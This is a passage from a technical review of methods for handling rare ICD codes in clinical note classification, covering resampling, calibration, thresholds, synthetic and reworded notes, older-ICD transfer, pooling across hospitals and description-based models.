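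SMOTE works poorly for text. It can interpolate word counts, but no doctor writes a note with 0.7 mentions of "adrenal crisis" and 0.3 of "Addison's disease". *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in tables of patient data, SMOTE can produce combinations of values that no real patient would have. A code with only three notes also has too few cases to provide the five neighbours that SMOTE uses by default.

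Oversampling and undersampling work on text, but they have side effects when each note has several codes. A MIMIC record has about 14, so copying a note for one code also adds cases of about 13 others. Suppose a researcher repeats a code's ten notes until each appears 100 times. If six of the ten patients also have high blood pressure, the code for high blood pressure gains 594 cases. If one of the ten notes also has a second rare code that originally appeared on only three notes, that code goes from 3 cases to 102, and 100 of them are the same note. This makes it even harder for the model to learn which words belong to which code.

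Undersampling notes with a common code also removes examples of the rare codes that appear in them. If a researcher discards half of the notes with high blood pressure, the first rare code loses three of its ten notes on average.

Resampling also cannot balance all the codes at once. The average prior is the number of codes per note divided by the number of codes in the list, which is about 14/26,000, or 0.05%. Bringing every code to 50% would require an average of 13,000 codes per note. Weighting the loss avoids these problems because each code has its own loss term, so a note can count 100 times for one code and once for the rest.

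### A comparison on biomedical data

The broadest recent test of these methods dates from May 2026. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, compared them on three tasks, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- predicting death in intensive care from tables of MIMIC-III data (14.2 negative cases for each positive one)
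- recognizing sentences from medical case reports that describe a harmful drug effect (9.8 to 1)
- recognizing abnormal bone X-rays (5 to 1, after the researchers removed some abnormal ones)

Besides resampling and weights, they tested direct metric optimization, which trains the network on a smooth approximation of F1 instead of cross-entropy. For each method, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on separate validation data and averaged five training runs. The table shows F1 on the test data and leaves out a second version of logistic regression, which also did best on the original data.

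| Task and model | Original data | Oversampling | Weights | Direct F1 | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death: logistic regression | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.590 | – | 0.500 | 0.591 |
| Death: random forest | 0.755 | 0.764 | 0.770 | – | 0.741 | 0.650 |
| Death: neural network | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.658 | 0.695 |
| Text: BiLSTM | 0.567 | 0.565 | 0.551 | 0.450 | 0.449 | – |
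| Text: BERT | 0.743 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.720 | – |
| X-rays: DenseNet | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.723 | – |
| X-rays: DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.714 | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that oversampling and weights help powerful models, that direct optimization helps mainly with text and images, and that undersampling and SMOTE do harm. The evidence against undersampling and SMOTE is strong, since both lowered F1 every time. The other methods help less consistently. Weights lowered F1 for two of the neural networks for tables and images, and most gains elsewhere are under 0.02.

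BERT, the model most like those used for coding, gained the most from oversampling. Its recall rose from 0.707 to 0.768 with no loss of precision. The model trained without oversampling also had a tuned threshold, so a shift in the prior alone can't explain the gain. Oversampling may have helped BERT learn the wording better. But F1 varied by about 0.03 between runs of the same model, nearly as much as oversampling raised it.

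Direct optimization also made BERT worse at ranking sentences. The area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.800 to 0.737, even though F1 rose. A hospital that wanted a different balance of misses and false alarms might do better with the original model.

These results are hard to apply to rare codes. The text task had a single label to predict and 1,364 positive training sentences, whereas most codes in MIMIC-IV are assigned to fewer notes than that.

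### Cancer registries

Research in 2022 on cancer pathology reports, which registries use to record the site and type of each tumour, had already shown that some remedies involve a trade-off between performance on common and rare classes. *Class imbalance in out-of-distribution datasets* (De Angeli, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested a convolutional network on reports that differed from its training data because clinical text had changed over time. The network performed worse on these reports, partly because of the imbalance among cancer types.

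Among the ensembles tested, which combine the outputs of several models, a new class-specialized ensemble had the best macro-F1 for rare cancers, while ordinary ensembles did better on the most common classes and had higher micro-F1.

Blanchard's group, working on the same kind of registry data, found the same trade-off with class weights. Macro-F1 rose but micro-F1 fell. They proposed a method that gives the model new information about rare classes in the form of keywords. For each type of tumour, they collected names and synonyms from medical vocabularies. Training then went as follows:

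1. The model computes its usual loss on a batch of 128 reports.
2. The program draws 128 classes at random, regardless of how common they are.
3. For each class it joins five keywords or short phrases into a tiny document.
4. The model computes its loss on these documents as well, and training reduces the sum of the two losses.

On 177,185 reports, the keywords raised micro-F1 and macro-F1 for tumour site, subsite and cell type. Macro-F1 rose most for cell type, the task with the largest share of rare classes. Accuracy improved for classes with fewer than 50 training reports and stayed about the same for common ones. The phrases the network associated with corneal tumours also became specific to the cornea.

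For fields without a suitable vocabulary, Blanchard and colleagues took the keywords from the training reports themselves. They ranked words and two-word phrases by normalized pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word $x$ and a class $y$ occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI} = \frac{1}{-\log p(x,y)}\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

A word that appears in all of a class's reports and nowhere else gets the maximum score of 1. In a test on 4.4 million reports, these keywords also improved macro-F1 but slightly lowered micro-F1. The ranking is risky for a class with three reports, because a patient's unusual medication or a typing error can also score highly.

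The method is easiest to apply when each report has one class. For a discharge summary with 14 codes, the keywords for each code would have to come from a vocabulary or from comparing many notes.

### Most alerts for a rare disease are false

Remedies that make a classifier assign rare codes more readily also produce false alarms, and at low prevalence these quickly outnumber the true cases. For a medical test, precision is usually called the positive predictive value, and it depends on the prevalence $\pi$:

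$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test correctly classifies as negative. If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 patients, 100 in a million have it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would detect 90 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 patients, producing 9,999 false alerts. Only 0.9% of all its alerts would be correct.

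| Specificity | True alerts per million | False alarms per million | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

On a test set where half the patients have the disease, 98.9% of the alerts from the test in the first row would be correct.

False alarms also add up across codes. MIMIC-IV has 18,143 ICD-10 codes with fewer than ten cases each. A model with 99.9% specificity on each of these codes would add about 18 wrong codes per note, more than the number of correct codes on a typical note.

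### Restoring the real prevalence

If a model has learned from balanced data, its probabilities are right only for balanced data. When the share of cases is the only thing that differs, a short formula corrects them. With a share $\pi_{\text{train}}$ in training and $\pi$ in use, the corrected odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}.$$

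If the model gives a patient a probability of 0.9 after 50:50 training, but the disease affects 1 in 10,000, correcting for the real prevalence lowers the odds from 9 to 9/9,999, a probability of about 0.0009. The patient is nine times as likely as an average patient to have the disease, but still almost certainly doesn't have it.

| Probability after 50:50 training | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
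|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 |

Almost all the patients worth a doctor's attention therefore get scores above 0.999, where 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to very different probabilities after correction. Few networks are that accurate near 1, so a correction that is exact in theory can still give poor probabilities.

Like any correction for the prior, the formula also requires each class to look the same in training as in use. This condition fails if, for example, the training cases come from a specialist clinic and the other training notes from a general ward, because the model may have learned to recognize the clinic.

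### Damage to calibration

Several studies have measured how much imbalance corrections distort predicted probabilities when the model isn't recalibrated afterwards. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated patients with up to 24 predictors and trained logistic regression on the original, oversampled, undersampled and SMOTE data. They measured the calibration intercept, the amount to add to a model's logits to make its probabilities right on average. It stayed close to 0 without correction but was strongly negative after correction, which means the corrected models greatly overestimated risk.

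| Share of patients with the event | Shift that the prevalence formula predicts | Median intercept after imbalance correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

The measured shifts are close to what the formula predicts for a change from the real share to 50:50. The corrections did little except change the prior, and they never improved the median AUC. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data corrected the average predicted risk in nearly every scenario. The exception was an undersampled model trained with 24 predictors on about 25 patients with the event and 25 without.

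The same study includes a real example of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model found only 31% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 (the share of malignant tumours in the training data) gave similar results to correcting the imbalance, with sensitivity of 69% to 75% and specificity of 74% to 78%. Unlike correcting the imbalance, lowering the threshold left the model's probabilities accurate.

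Later work extended this to other kinds of models. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025), a simulation study by Alex Carriero's group in Utrecht, again found overestimated risks, which recalibration could not always correct. Andersen and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in all, correcting each to a 1:1 class ratio. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

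In a model for undiagnosed diabetes, for instance, oversampling left the AUC at 0.83 but worsened the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. The only clear gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements, which also increased the Brier score sevenfold and reduced the area under the precision-recall curve.

Chen and colleagues object that van den Goorbergh's study covered only logistic regression on tabular data. Their results for logistic regression agree with that study, but BERT's higher F1 after imbalance correction suggests that correction may sometimes improve what a network learns from text. They did not measure calibration. The two findings are compatible, because a model can find more of the positive sentences and still give wrong probabilities. A researcher who oversamples notes for a model like BERT should therefore adjust its predicted probabilities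 to the real prevalence and check them on unaltered data.

That check is difficult for rare codes. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups notes by the model's predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual share of cases. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* reports this error by code frequency on MIMIC-III. For the rarest tenth of codes, the simplest model had an error of 0.00009, half that of the best-calibrated model overall (0.00018), although its macro-F1 was 11% against 28%. A model can get a tiny error on a rare code by always giving it a probability of zero, because the average gap then equals the code's prevalence. Pooling the rare codes and looking only at predictions above, say, 10% would be more informative.

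### Orthopaedic notes at two prevalences

Few studies of clinical text test both balanced and natural data. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both, using notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi from a hospital in Pakistan. The models sorted each note into one of six categories, such as spinal or hip disorders. The natural collection had 134,979 notes, and the balanced one had 18,000, split equally among the categories. The researchers' own model, IndicBERT-HPA, adds components for Hindi and Punjabi to an existing model.

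| Model | Macro-F1, balanced | Macro-F1, natural | Calibration error, balanced | Calibration error, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT-HPA | 0.818 | 0.879 | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| DistilBERT | 0.765 | 0.678 | 0.035 | 0.097 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.753 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.096 |
| IndicBERT | 0.594 | 0.724 | 0.003 | 0.082 |
| mDeBERTa | 0.368 | 0.746 | 0.008 | 0.085 |

Results on balanced data poorly predicted results on natural data. DistilBERT fell from second place to last, and mDeBERTa's score doubled. Four of the five models were also much worse calibrated on natural data. But Ali and colleagues trained separate models for each setting, so these figures don't show how a model trained on balanced notes would perform in a hospital. The models for natural data were also trained on over seven times as many notes.

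IndicBERT-HPA had an accuracy of 87.9% on the full natural test set but only 71.5% on 5,000 notes chosen randomly from it. Chance should account for a difference of about one point, so these numbers are hard to believe. The study also has no direct evidence on rare diseases, because its categories are broad and even the smallest has 2.6% of the notes.

It does show how much the mix of cases can vary within one hospital. Spinal disorders make up 2.9% of the English notes and 56.4% of the Punjabi ones. By the prevalence formula, a note with a 10% probability of a spinal disorder in the English collection would have an 83% probability in the Punjabi one, if the notes differed only in language and in the mix of cases.

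### When a missed case justifies more false alarms

A low predictive value isn't always a reason to reject a classifier. If a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed case costs $C_{FN}$, acting on an alert is worthwhile when the probability is above

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

Using a threshold of 0.1 implies that one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. The test with 99% specificity raises 111 false alarms for each case it finds, so its alerts are worth following up only if a missed case is more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true if the follow-up is a cheap blood test and the untreated disease is fatal, but it is unlikely if the follow-up is surgery.

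Van den Goorbergh and colleagues use a measure called net benefit to compare models on this basis:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{1}{N}\left(TP - \frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right).$$

Net benefit counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighting each false alarm by its harm relative to a missed case. For the test above, with a million patients and a threshold of 0.01, the bracket is $90 - 9{,}999/99$, or about −11, so not testing would be better. At a threshold of 0.005, for a disease where one miss is as bad as 199 false alarms, it is about +40. In the ovarian example, the models trained on corrected data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above. They overestimated the risk so much that they would have sent too many women for specialist surgery.

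Errors have different consequences in coding. Suppose a coder needs ten seconds to reject a wrong suggestion and five minutes to find a code the software missed. The threshold should then be 10/310, or about 3%, and the coder would tolerate up to 30 wrong suggestions for each correct one. Software that assigns codes without review needs a much higher threshold, because each false alarm puts a disease that the patient doesn't have into the record.

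None of these thresholds depends on how common the code is. If a miss does the same harm for every code, a false alarm does too, and the probabilities are accurate, one threshold is right for all of them. A lower threshold for a rare disease is justified when missing it does more harm, as with adrenal crisis, but not by rarity alone. Choosing thresholds to maximize each code's F1 doesn't account for differences in harm, so a railway accident code and an adrenal crisis code would be treated alike if they were equally hard to predict.

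Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data where possible, checking calibration, and then setting the threshold to get the desired balance of misses and false alarms. This is sound advice for codes with hundreds of cases. But a model can't estimate probabilities accurately for a code with only three cases, and no threshold can correctly separate patients it has ranked in the wrong order.

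## Adding training notes for rare codes

Reweighting, resampling and new thresholds do not add any new wording for a model to learn from. Researchers have therefore used language models to write new notes for rare codes and reused records coded under an earlier version of the ICD.

### How to make a synthetic discharge summary

Vo, Wu and Ding (2026), in *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*, generated 89,952 discharge summaries for about 7,900 of the 8,929 codes in MIMIC-III. The process has four steps:

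1. The program picks a realistic set of codes for the imaginary patient. If the rare code has one to nine training cases, it copies all the codes of a real patient who has it.
2. If the code has no training cases, the program looks for a sibling, a closely related code in the same family. It copies the codes of a real patient with the sibling and swaps in the rare code.
3. It builds a prompt with the official description of each code, synonyms from medical vocabularies, the code's place in the ICD hierarchy and excerpts from real summaries with similar codes.
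4. A language model writes the summary.

One of Vo's examples is chronic respiratory failure with low oxygen, a code with seven training cases. The copied set adds chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure and diabetes. In another example, stage 3 kidney disease takes the place of stage 2, and the patient's diabetes and heart failure stay. (The examples use ICD-10 codes although MIMIC-III uses ICD-9, so they only illustrate the method.)

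The swap assumes that sibling codes occur with the same other conditions. That is plausible for two stages of kidney disease. But if endomyocardial fibrosis replaced its sibling alcoholic cardiomyopathy, the imaginary patient might keep the real patient's alcohol dependence and liver disease.

Rarer codes get more synthetic notes, according to the formula

$$n_{\text{synthetic}} = \min\left(\frac{\alpha M}{\log(n_{\text{real}}+5)},\; M\right),$$

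with $M = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. For the code with seven real cases, this is 25/log 12, or about 10 notes.

| Real training cases | Synthetic notes by the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 6.2 |
| 99 | 5.4 |

Vo and colleagues also state that codes with no real cases get the maximum of 50 notes, but the formula gives them only about 16 and never gives any code 50. Either a separate rule applied to these codes or they got fewer notes than stated. The total number of notes can't show which, because only about 240 codes have no training cases. The total does confirm that the formula uses the natural logarithm, because base-10 logarithms would give every code with fewer than 100 cases at least 12 notes, and the actual average is 11.

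### A small gain without a control

Vo and colleagues tested the notes on PLM-ICD and on GKI-ICD, a model that draws on outside knowledge about the codes.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Precision at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 10.4% → 11.1% | 59.8% → 60.2% | 77.1% → 77.3% |
| GKI-ICD | 12.3% → 13.2% | 61.2% → 61.9% | 77.7% → 78.3% |

If macro-F1 here is the plain average over all 8,929 codes, PLM-ICD's gain is the same as raising 63 codes from an F1 of 0 to 1.

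Extra training alone could explain part of the improvement. Vo and colleagues trained finished models further with the synthetic notes, but they report no comparison with models given the same amount of further training on real notes. Micro-F1 and precision at 8 also rose, and both depend mostly on common codes. The copied code sets contain many common codes, so the synthetic notes may have improved performance on those too. The study doesn't report scores by code frequency, which would show which codes improved.

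It also does not report how much results vary between training runs. Liu and Nguyen report a standard deviation of 2.3 points for PLM-ICD's macro-F1 on the more frequent ICD-10 codes. Runs that continue from the same finished model should vary less, but a gain of 0.7 points still needs repeated runs to be convincing.

The synthetic notes do little to change the class prior. If the real notes stay in the training set, the code with seven cases goes from 7 of 47,723 notes (0.015%) to 17 of 137,675 (0.012%), a slight drop in share. Any improvement for such a code has to come from the model learning its wording better.

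### Notes written by GPT-3.5

Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, had earlier measured the effect on rare codes directly. They chose 114 ICD-10 codes with fewer than 100 training notes in MIMIC-IV, all from ten families such as type 1 diabetes and fractures of the skull and face. Sixteen had no training notes.

Vo's method of choosing code sets follows that of Falis and colleagues. They copied the code sets of real patients until each code with real cases had 100 cases, and randomly dropped up to five other codes from each copy for variety. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then wrote 9,606 summaries from the code descriptions alone. Falis and colleagues trained three older coding models with and without these summaries and tested them on real notes.

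| Model | Micro-F1, all codes | Micro-F1, 114 codes | Macro-F1, 114 codes | Out-of-family error rate, 114 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 53.7% → 53.5% | 17.4% → 20.7% | 6.6% → 11.9% | 83.8% → 79.8% |
| LAAT | 57.3% → 57.2% | 26.8% → 25.7% | 14.5% → 15.0% | 74.0% → 73.7% |
| MultiResCNN | 55.7% → 54.7% | 26.8% → 30.4% | 13.9% → 17.7% | 69.7% → 70.4% |

An out-of-family error occurs when a model misses a code and predicts no other code from the same family. These errors became slightly more common for MultiResCNN on the 114 codes, but across all codes in the ten families they fell for every model, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. When models trained with synthetic notes missed a code in these families, they therefore more often predicted another code from the same family.

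Unlike Vo's notes, these greatly increase the priors of the chosen codes. A code with five real notes goes from 5 of 110,442 training notes to 100 of 120,048, which raises its log-odds by about 2.9. A lower threshold for these codes might have produced some of the same gain. A threshold couldn't have helped with codes that had no real training notes, but the synthetic notes barely helped with those. The models correctly predicted only one of them, a type of jaw fracture.

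Four British clinicians scored ten of the synthetic summaries and ten real ones from 1 to 5. They rated the rare conditions in the synthetic notes at least as correct as those in the real notes (4.5 against 4.4), but rated the hospital stays less plausible (2.3 against 4.8). The synthetic notes also scored lower for overall clinical acceptability (2.2 against 4.6). The clinicians often disagreed on exact scores, but the differences in plausibility and acceptability are large.

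Their comments suggest why such notes may teach a classifier little. GPT-3.5 tended to copy every diagnosis from the prompt word for word, producing phrases such as "anaemia, which was unspecified". It listed complications of diabetes without connecting them, and gave impacted ear wax as much prominence as critical conditions. A classifier can learn the official name of a disease from these notes, but not the shorthand or indirect wording that doctors use. For the patient who drank bleach, such a note might mention a caustic substance but not bleach.

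Newer methods try to make the text more realistic. *Instruction-Tuning LLaMA for Synthetic Medical Note Generation in Swedish and English* (Kiefer, Alabi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a language model to write notes from code descriptions and reports more varied and coherent text. *RareSyn* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) starts from real records similar to those of a rare disease and replaces the key symptoms and test results. But *Generation of Bilingual Synthetic Clinical Notes for Realistic Data Augmentation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing generators often fail to reproduce the style and structure of real notes.

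### Rewording real notes

A language model can also reword existing notes, which keeps more clinical detail than writing new ones from a list of codes. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, reworded MIMIC notes in pieces of about 150 words and added the reworded notes to PLM-ICD's training data. On 391 ICD-10 codes with ten cases each, micro-F1 rose from 3.6% to 10.4% and macro-F1 from 1.3% to 4.5%. Across all 7,942 codes in the test, macro-F1 rose from 17.4% to 21.4%.

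Adding one reworded copy of every note leaves the proportion of notes with each code unchanged, so the gain must come from the new wording or from longer training. Longer training is a serious possibility because the model here trains for at most ten epochs (passes through the data), while Liu and Nguyen put PLM-ICD's usual training at about 20. Doubling the notes doubles the training done in ten epochs. In Edin's benchmark, PLM-ICD reached a macro-F1 of 21.1% on the same code list with real notes alone, almost exactly the score reached here with the reworded notes.

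Rewording also loses and distorts information. In a check of five long notes, Llama 3.1 preserved only 31% of the facts when it reworded whole notes and 79% when it reworded them piece by piece. However, working in pieces lowered the share of its statements supported by the original from 90% to 87%, because a piece of a note often lacks context. One model reported iron treatment for a patient who had only had an iron test. If rewording removes the only mention of a rare disease, the new note still carries the disease's code but contains nothing from which the classifier can learn it.

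### Learning from an older ICD version

MIMIC has over twice as many summaries with ICD-9 codes as with ICD-10 codes. An ordinary ICD-10 classifier can't train on the ICD-9 summaries, because it learns separate weights for each ICD-10 code and those summaries have no ICD-10 codes. Liu and Nguyen's DualLAAT can use them because it computes each code's weights from the code's official description.

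DualLAAT has one encoder for the note and another for the descriptions. The first gives a matrix $H$ with a column for each token of the note, and the second gives a matrix $C$ with a row for each code. The attention weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\tanh(CU)\,\tanh(VH)\bigr),$$

where all codes share the learned matrices $U$ and $V$. In PLM-ICD, the matrix $W$, with its separate row for each code, takes the place of $\tanh(CU)$.

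The descriptions of ICD-9 code 270.6 and ICD-10 code E72.20, for example, both refer to disorders of urea cycle metabolism. Training on an old note labeled 270.6 teaches the model to connect that description with the right words in the text, which then helps with E72.20. Only 24.3% of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10, so most of the benefit would have to come from partial similarities like this one.

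Each training batch uses codes from a single ICD version. To save computation, the model scores only 8,192 codes per batch, consisting of those that appear on the batch's notes and a random sample of the rest. A rare ICD-10 code therefore serves as a negative example in only about a third of the ICD-10 batches. This raises its learned odds roughly threefold and may be one reason DualLAAT has a higher macro-F1 than PLM-ICD even without the old notes.

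The researchers added about 193,000 training notes with ICD-9 codes to 89,000 with ICD-10 codes. On the 18,143 ICD-10 codes with fewer than ten cases, micro-F1 rose from 8.4% to 10.7% for a simple version of DualLAAT with a convolutional encoder. For a stronger version with a recurrent encoder, macro-F1 on the full list of 26,085 codes rose from 10.2% to 11.2% and micro-F1 from 56.6% to 57.1%. The improvement therefore did not make the model worse on common codes. Separate scores for rare codes with and without a close ICD-9 equivalent would help show whether the descriptions carry over as intended or the extra notes simply improve how the model processes clinical text in general.

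Rare ICD-9 codes gained even more from the combined data, rising from 7.2% to 10.9%, but this result is less reliable. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap in time and use different patient numbers, so the same patient may be in the training notes from one database and the test notes from the other. A model could then recognise a rare case it has already seen. The ICD-10 result hardly has this problem, because Liu and Nguyen found only one patient in the ICD-10 test set who also had notes in MIMIC-IV's ICD-9 data.

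### Gain and cost

On full code lists, adding Vo's synthetic notes raises macro-F1 by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and adding the older records raises it by 1.0 point. The gains are only roughly comparable because the code lists and models differ.

The methods differ more in how much computing they require. Vo and colleagues had to generate 90,000 summaries for training, and they describe the gain as marginal relative to the computing required. Liu, Soni and Nguyen used about 1,800 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to reword 4.6 million notes in several versions, although most of these were not needed for ICD coding. Older records don't have to be generated, but adding them increased the training time of the stronger DualLAAT from 18 to 57 hours. The resulting model can code in both ICD versions, while training three separate PLM-ICD models for the same datasets took 95 hours.

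A hospital with usable old records should therefore try those before synthetic notes. Old records contain real doctors' wording, and because they add new cases, the ICD-10 results are harder to attribute to extra training alone. Synthetic notes remain an option for diseases the hospital has never recorded, though Falis's results for such codes are discouraging.

### Do generators neglect rare conditions?

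A model that generates patient records learns from the same uneven data as a classifier, so it may under-represent the conditions for which researchers need more examples. *AdaPCLA* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models that generate sequences of diagnosis codes by measuring what share of the code pairs in generated visits also occur together in real training records. For HALO, an earlier generator, the share on MIMIC-III was 83% for all pairs but 5.2% for pairs with rare codes. Some unseen pairs may be medically possible, but the gap is very large.

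AdaPCLA starts training by correcting the logits for the full prior, as in logit adjustment. This brings the probabilities of rare codes close to 50%, where small changes in the logit have the most effect. AdaPCLA then gradually reduces the correction to zero, so the generator works without it by the end of training.

Removing the correction gradually matters because a model trained with a fixed correction learns to compensate for it. For a code in 10 of 100,000 visits, the full correction adds 9.2 to the logit, so the model lowers its own logit by 9.2, on top of the −9.2 that the prior already requires. If the correction is then removed, the model almost never generates the code. Cui and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they removed a fixed correction after training.

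With the gradual version, the share of rare pairs that occur in real records rose from 5.2% to 11.1% on MIMIC-III and from 5.0% to 8.2% on MIMIC-IV, though most still did not occur in real records. Classifiers trained on the generated records also did better on real patients, but they predicted only 25 diagnoses. AdaPCLA also generates codes rather than notes.

Vo and Falis largely avoid implausible combinations by copying code sets from real patients, but their language models can still describe a rare disease in generic terms. Liu, Soni and Nguyen saw a related tendency in reworded notes, which often left out anatomical details and medical devices and added more general concepts.

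### Pooling records across hospitals

More real cases would be better than synthetic ones. If 20 similar hospitals each have three notes with a rare code, together they have 60. Pooling the notes leaves the code's prior the same, but the model sees far more of the ways doctors describe the disease. The best evidence that this would help is the Danish study, in which macro-F1 rose by 22 points as the number of patients grew, though it did not compare one hospital with several.

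Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing notes. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own notes and shares only the changes to the model, which a central server combines. Chen, He and colleagues trained an ICD-10 model this way across three hospitals (*Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, 2022). Xu and Dray report that it did better than models trained at single hospitals (*Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings*, 2025).

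Xu and Dray divided MIMIC-IV among 20 simulated hospitals and got results close to those of ordinary training. But they required at least ten notes per code at each site, or 200 in total, which left only 1,085 ICD-10 codes and excluded those that stand to gain most from pooling. All the notes also came from one real hospital, so the experiment couldn't test whether differences in wording and coding habits between hospitals would cancel out the benefit.

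*A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes coding models trained on up to 500,000 real episodes from across a hospital network in Adelaide. The current version has a pooled F1 of 71%, which falls to 58% without the routine dialysis visits that make up much of the total. Neither score separates rare codes from common ones, so the scores don't show whether the larger training set helped with rare codes.

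## Using code descriptions and relations between codes

A code that appears in only three training notes still has an official description. It usually also has synonyms in medical vocabularies, a place in the ICD hierarchy and a few codes that tend to appear with it. For stage 3 chronic kidney disease (N18.3), for example, Vo and colleagues list the synonyms "CKD stage 3" and "moderate kidney dysfunction", the parent heading N18 and the codes for other stages. They gave this information to a language model that writes synthetic notes, but a classifier can also use it directly.

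PLM-ICD has to learn each code's attention weights and scoring vector from that code's own notes. If a model computes them from the code's description instead, as DualLAAT does for its attention weights, it can apply what it has learned from common codes to rare ones. For instance, it may learn from thousands of notes how the word "fracture" in a description relates to the text of a note, which helps with a fracture code that appears in few training notes.

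### From descriptions to synonyms and relations

Some early work used descriptions to assign zero-shot codes, which have no training notes. In *Generalized Zero-shot ICD Coding*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested an adapted version of a 2018 model by Rios and Kavuluru. The model computes each code's scoring vector from its description and its neighbours in the ICD hierarchy. On 85 zero-shot codes in MIMIC-III, it had a micro AUC of 89% but never assigned any of them. It ranked the notes fairly well, but it had no positive training examples to raise these codes' scores.

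Song and colleagues therefore generated positive examples, in the form of feature vectors rather than notes:

1. A trained coding model converts each real note into one feature vector per code.
2. A generator network learns to produce such vectors from code descriptions, while a second network learns to tell them from real ones.
3. A zero-shot code has no real vectors, so those of its nearest sibling in the hierarchy take their place.
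4. The generator produces 256 vectors for each zero-shot code, and the code's classifier trains on them as positive examples.

Micro-F1 on the zero-shot codes rose from 0 to 20.9%, with a precision of 22.5% and a recall of 19.5%. For codes with up to five training notes, recall rose from 1.3% to 19.0%, but precision fell from 64% to 28%. The micro AUC on zero-shot codes rose only from 89% to 92%, so the ranking of notes improved much less than F1. A lower threshold for these codes might have produced some of the same gain, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

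Borrowing from sibling codes can also blur the differences between them. Song's group used a separate network to find the keywords that best matched the generated vectors. For accidental poisoning by isopropyl alcohol, the top keywords included "intoxicated", "alcoholic" and "alcoholism", which fit ordinary drinking better than swallowing rubbing alcohol.

Official descriptions also miss much of what doctors write. Yuan, Tan and Huang (2022), in *Code Synonyms Do Matter*, give the example of unspecified hypothyroidism, which a note may record as "low t4". Their model, the multiple synonyms matching network (MSMN), takes synonyms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies. It searches the note with each synonym separately, then keeps the strongest match in each dimension, because a note needs to contain only one of the synonyms.

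MSMN also does without a separate scoring vector for each code. It computes the logit as

$$z_i = v_i^{\top} W q_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the text vector for code $i$, $q_i$ comes from the code's synonyms and all codes share the matrix $W$. With vectors of 512 numbers, $W$ has about 262,000 entries. Separate vectors for the 8,929 codes in MIMIC-III would have 4.6 million, and most of them would belong to codes with very few notes.

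In a test on the 50 most frequent codes, shared scoring improved macro-F1 more than the synonyms did. Macro-F1 was 68.3% for the full model, 67.4% with the official description alone and 65.1% with a separate scoring vector for each code. Using 16 synonyms instead of eight lowered the full model's score to 66.9%, probably because codes have only about five synonyms on average and the program fills the remaining places with repeats.

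On the full code list, MSMN's macro-F1 was 10.3%, hardly better than LAAT's 9.9%. Its advantage is clearer in the later comparison by Cheng and colleagues, who scored the models separately by code frequency. On MIMIC-III, MSMN did better than PLM-CA on codes with one to ten training cases but worse on all more common codes. MSMN's older text encoder, an LSTM, may explain its weaker results on common codes.

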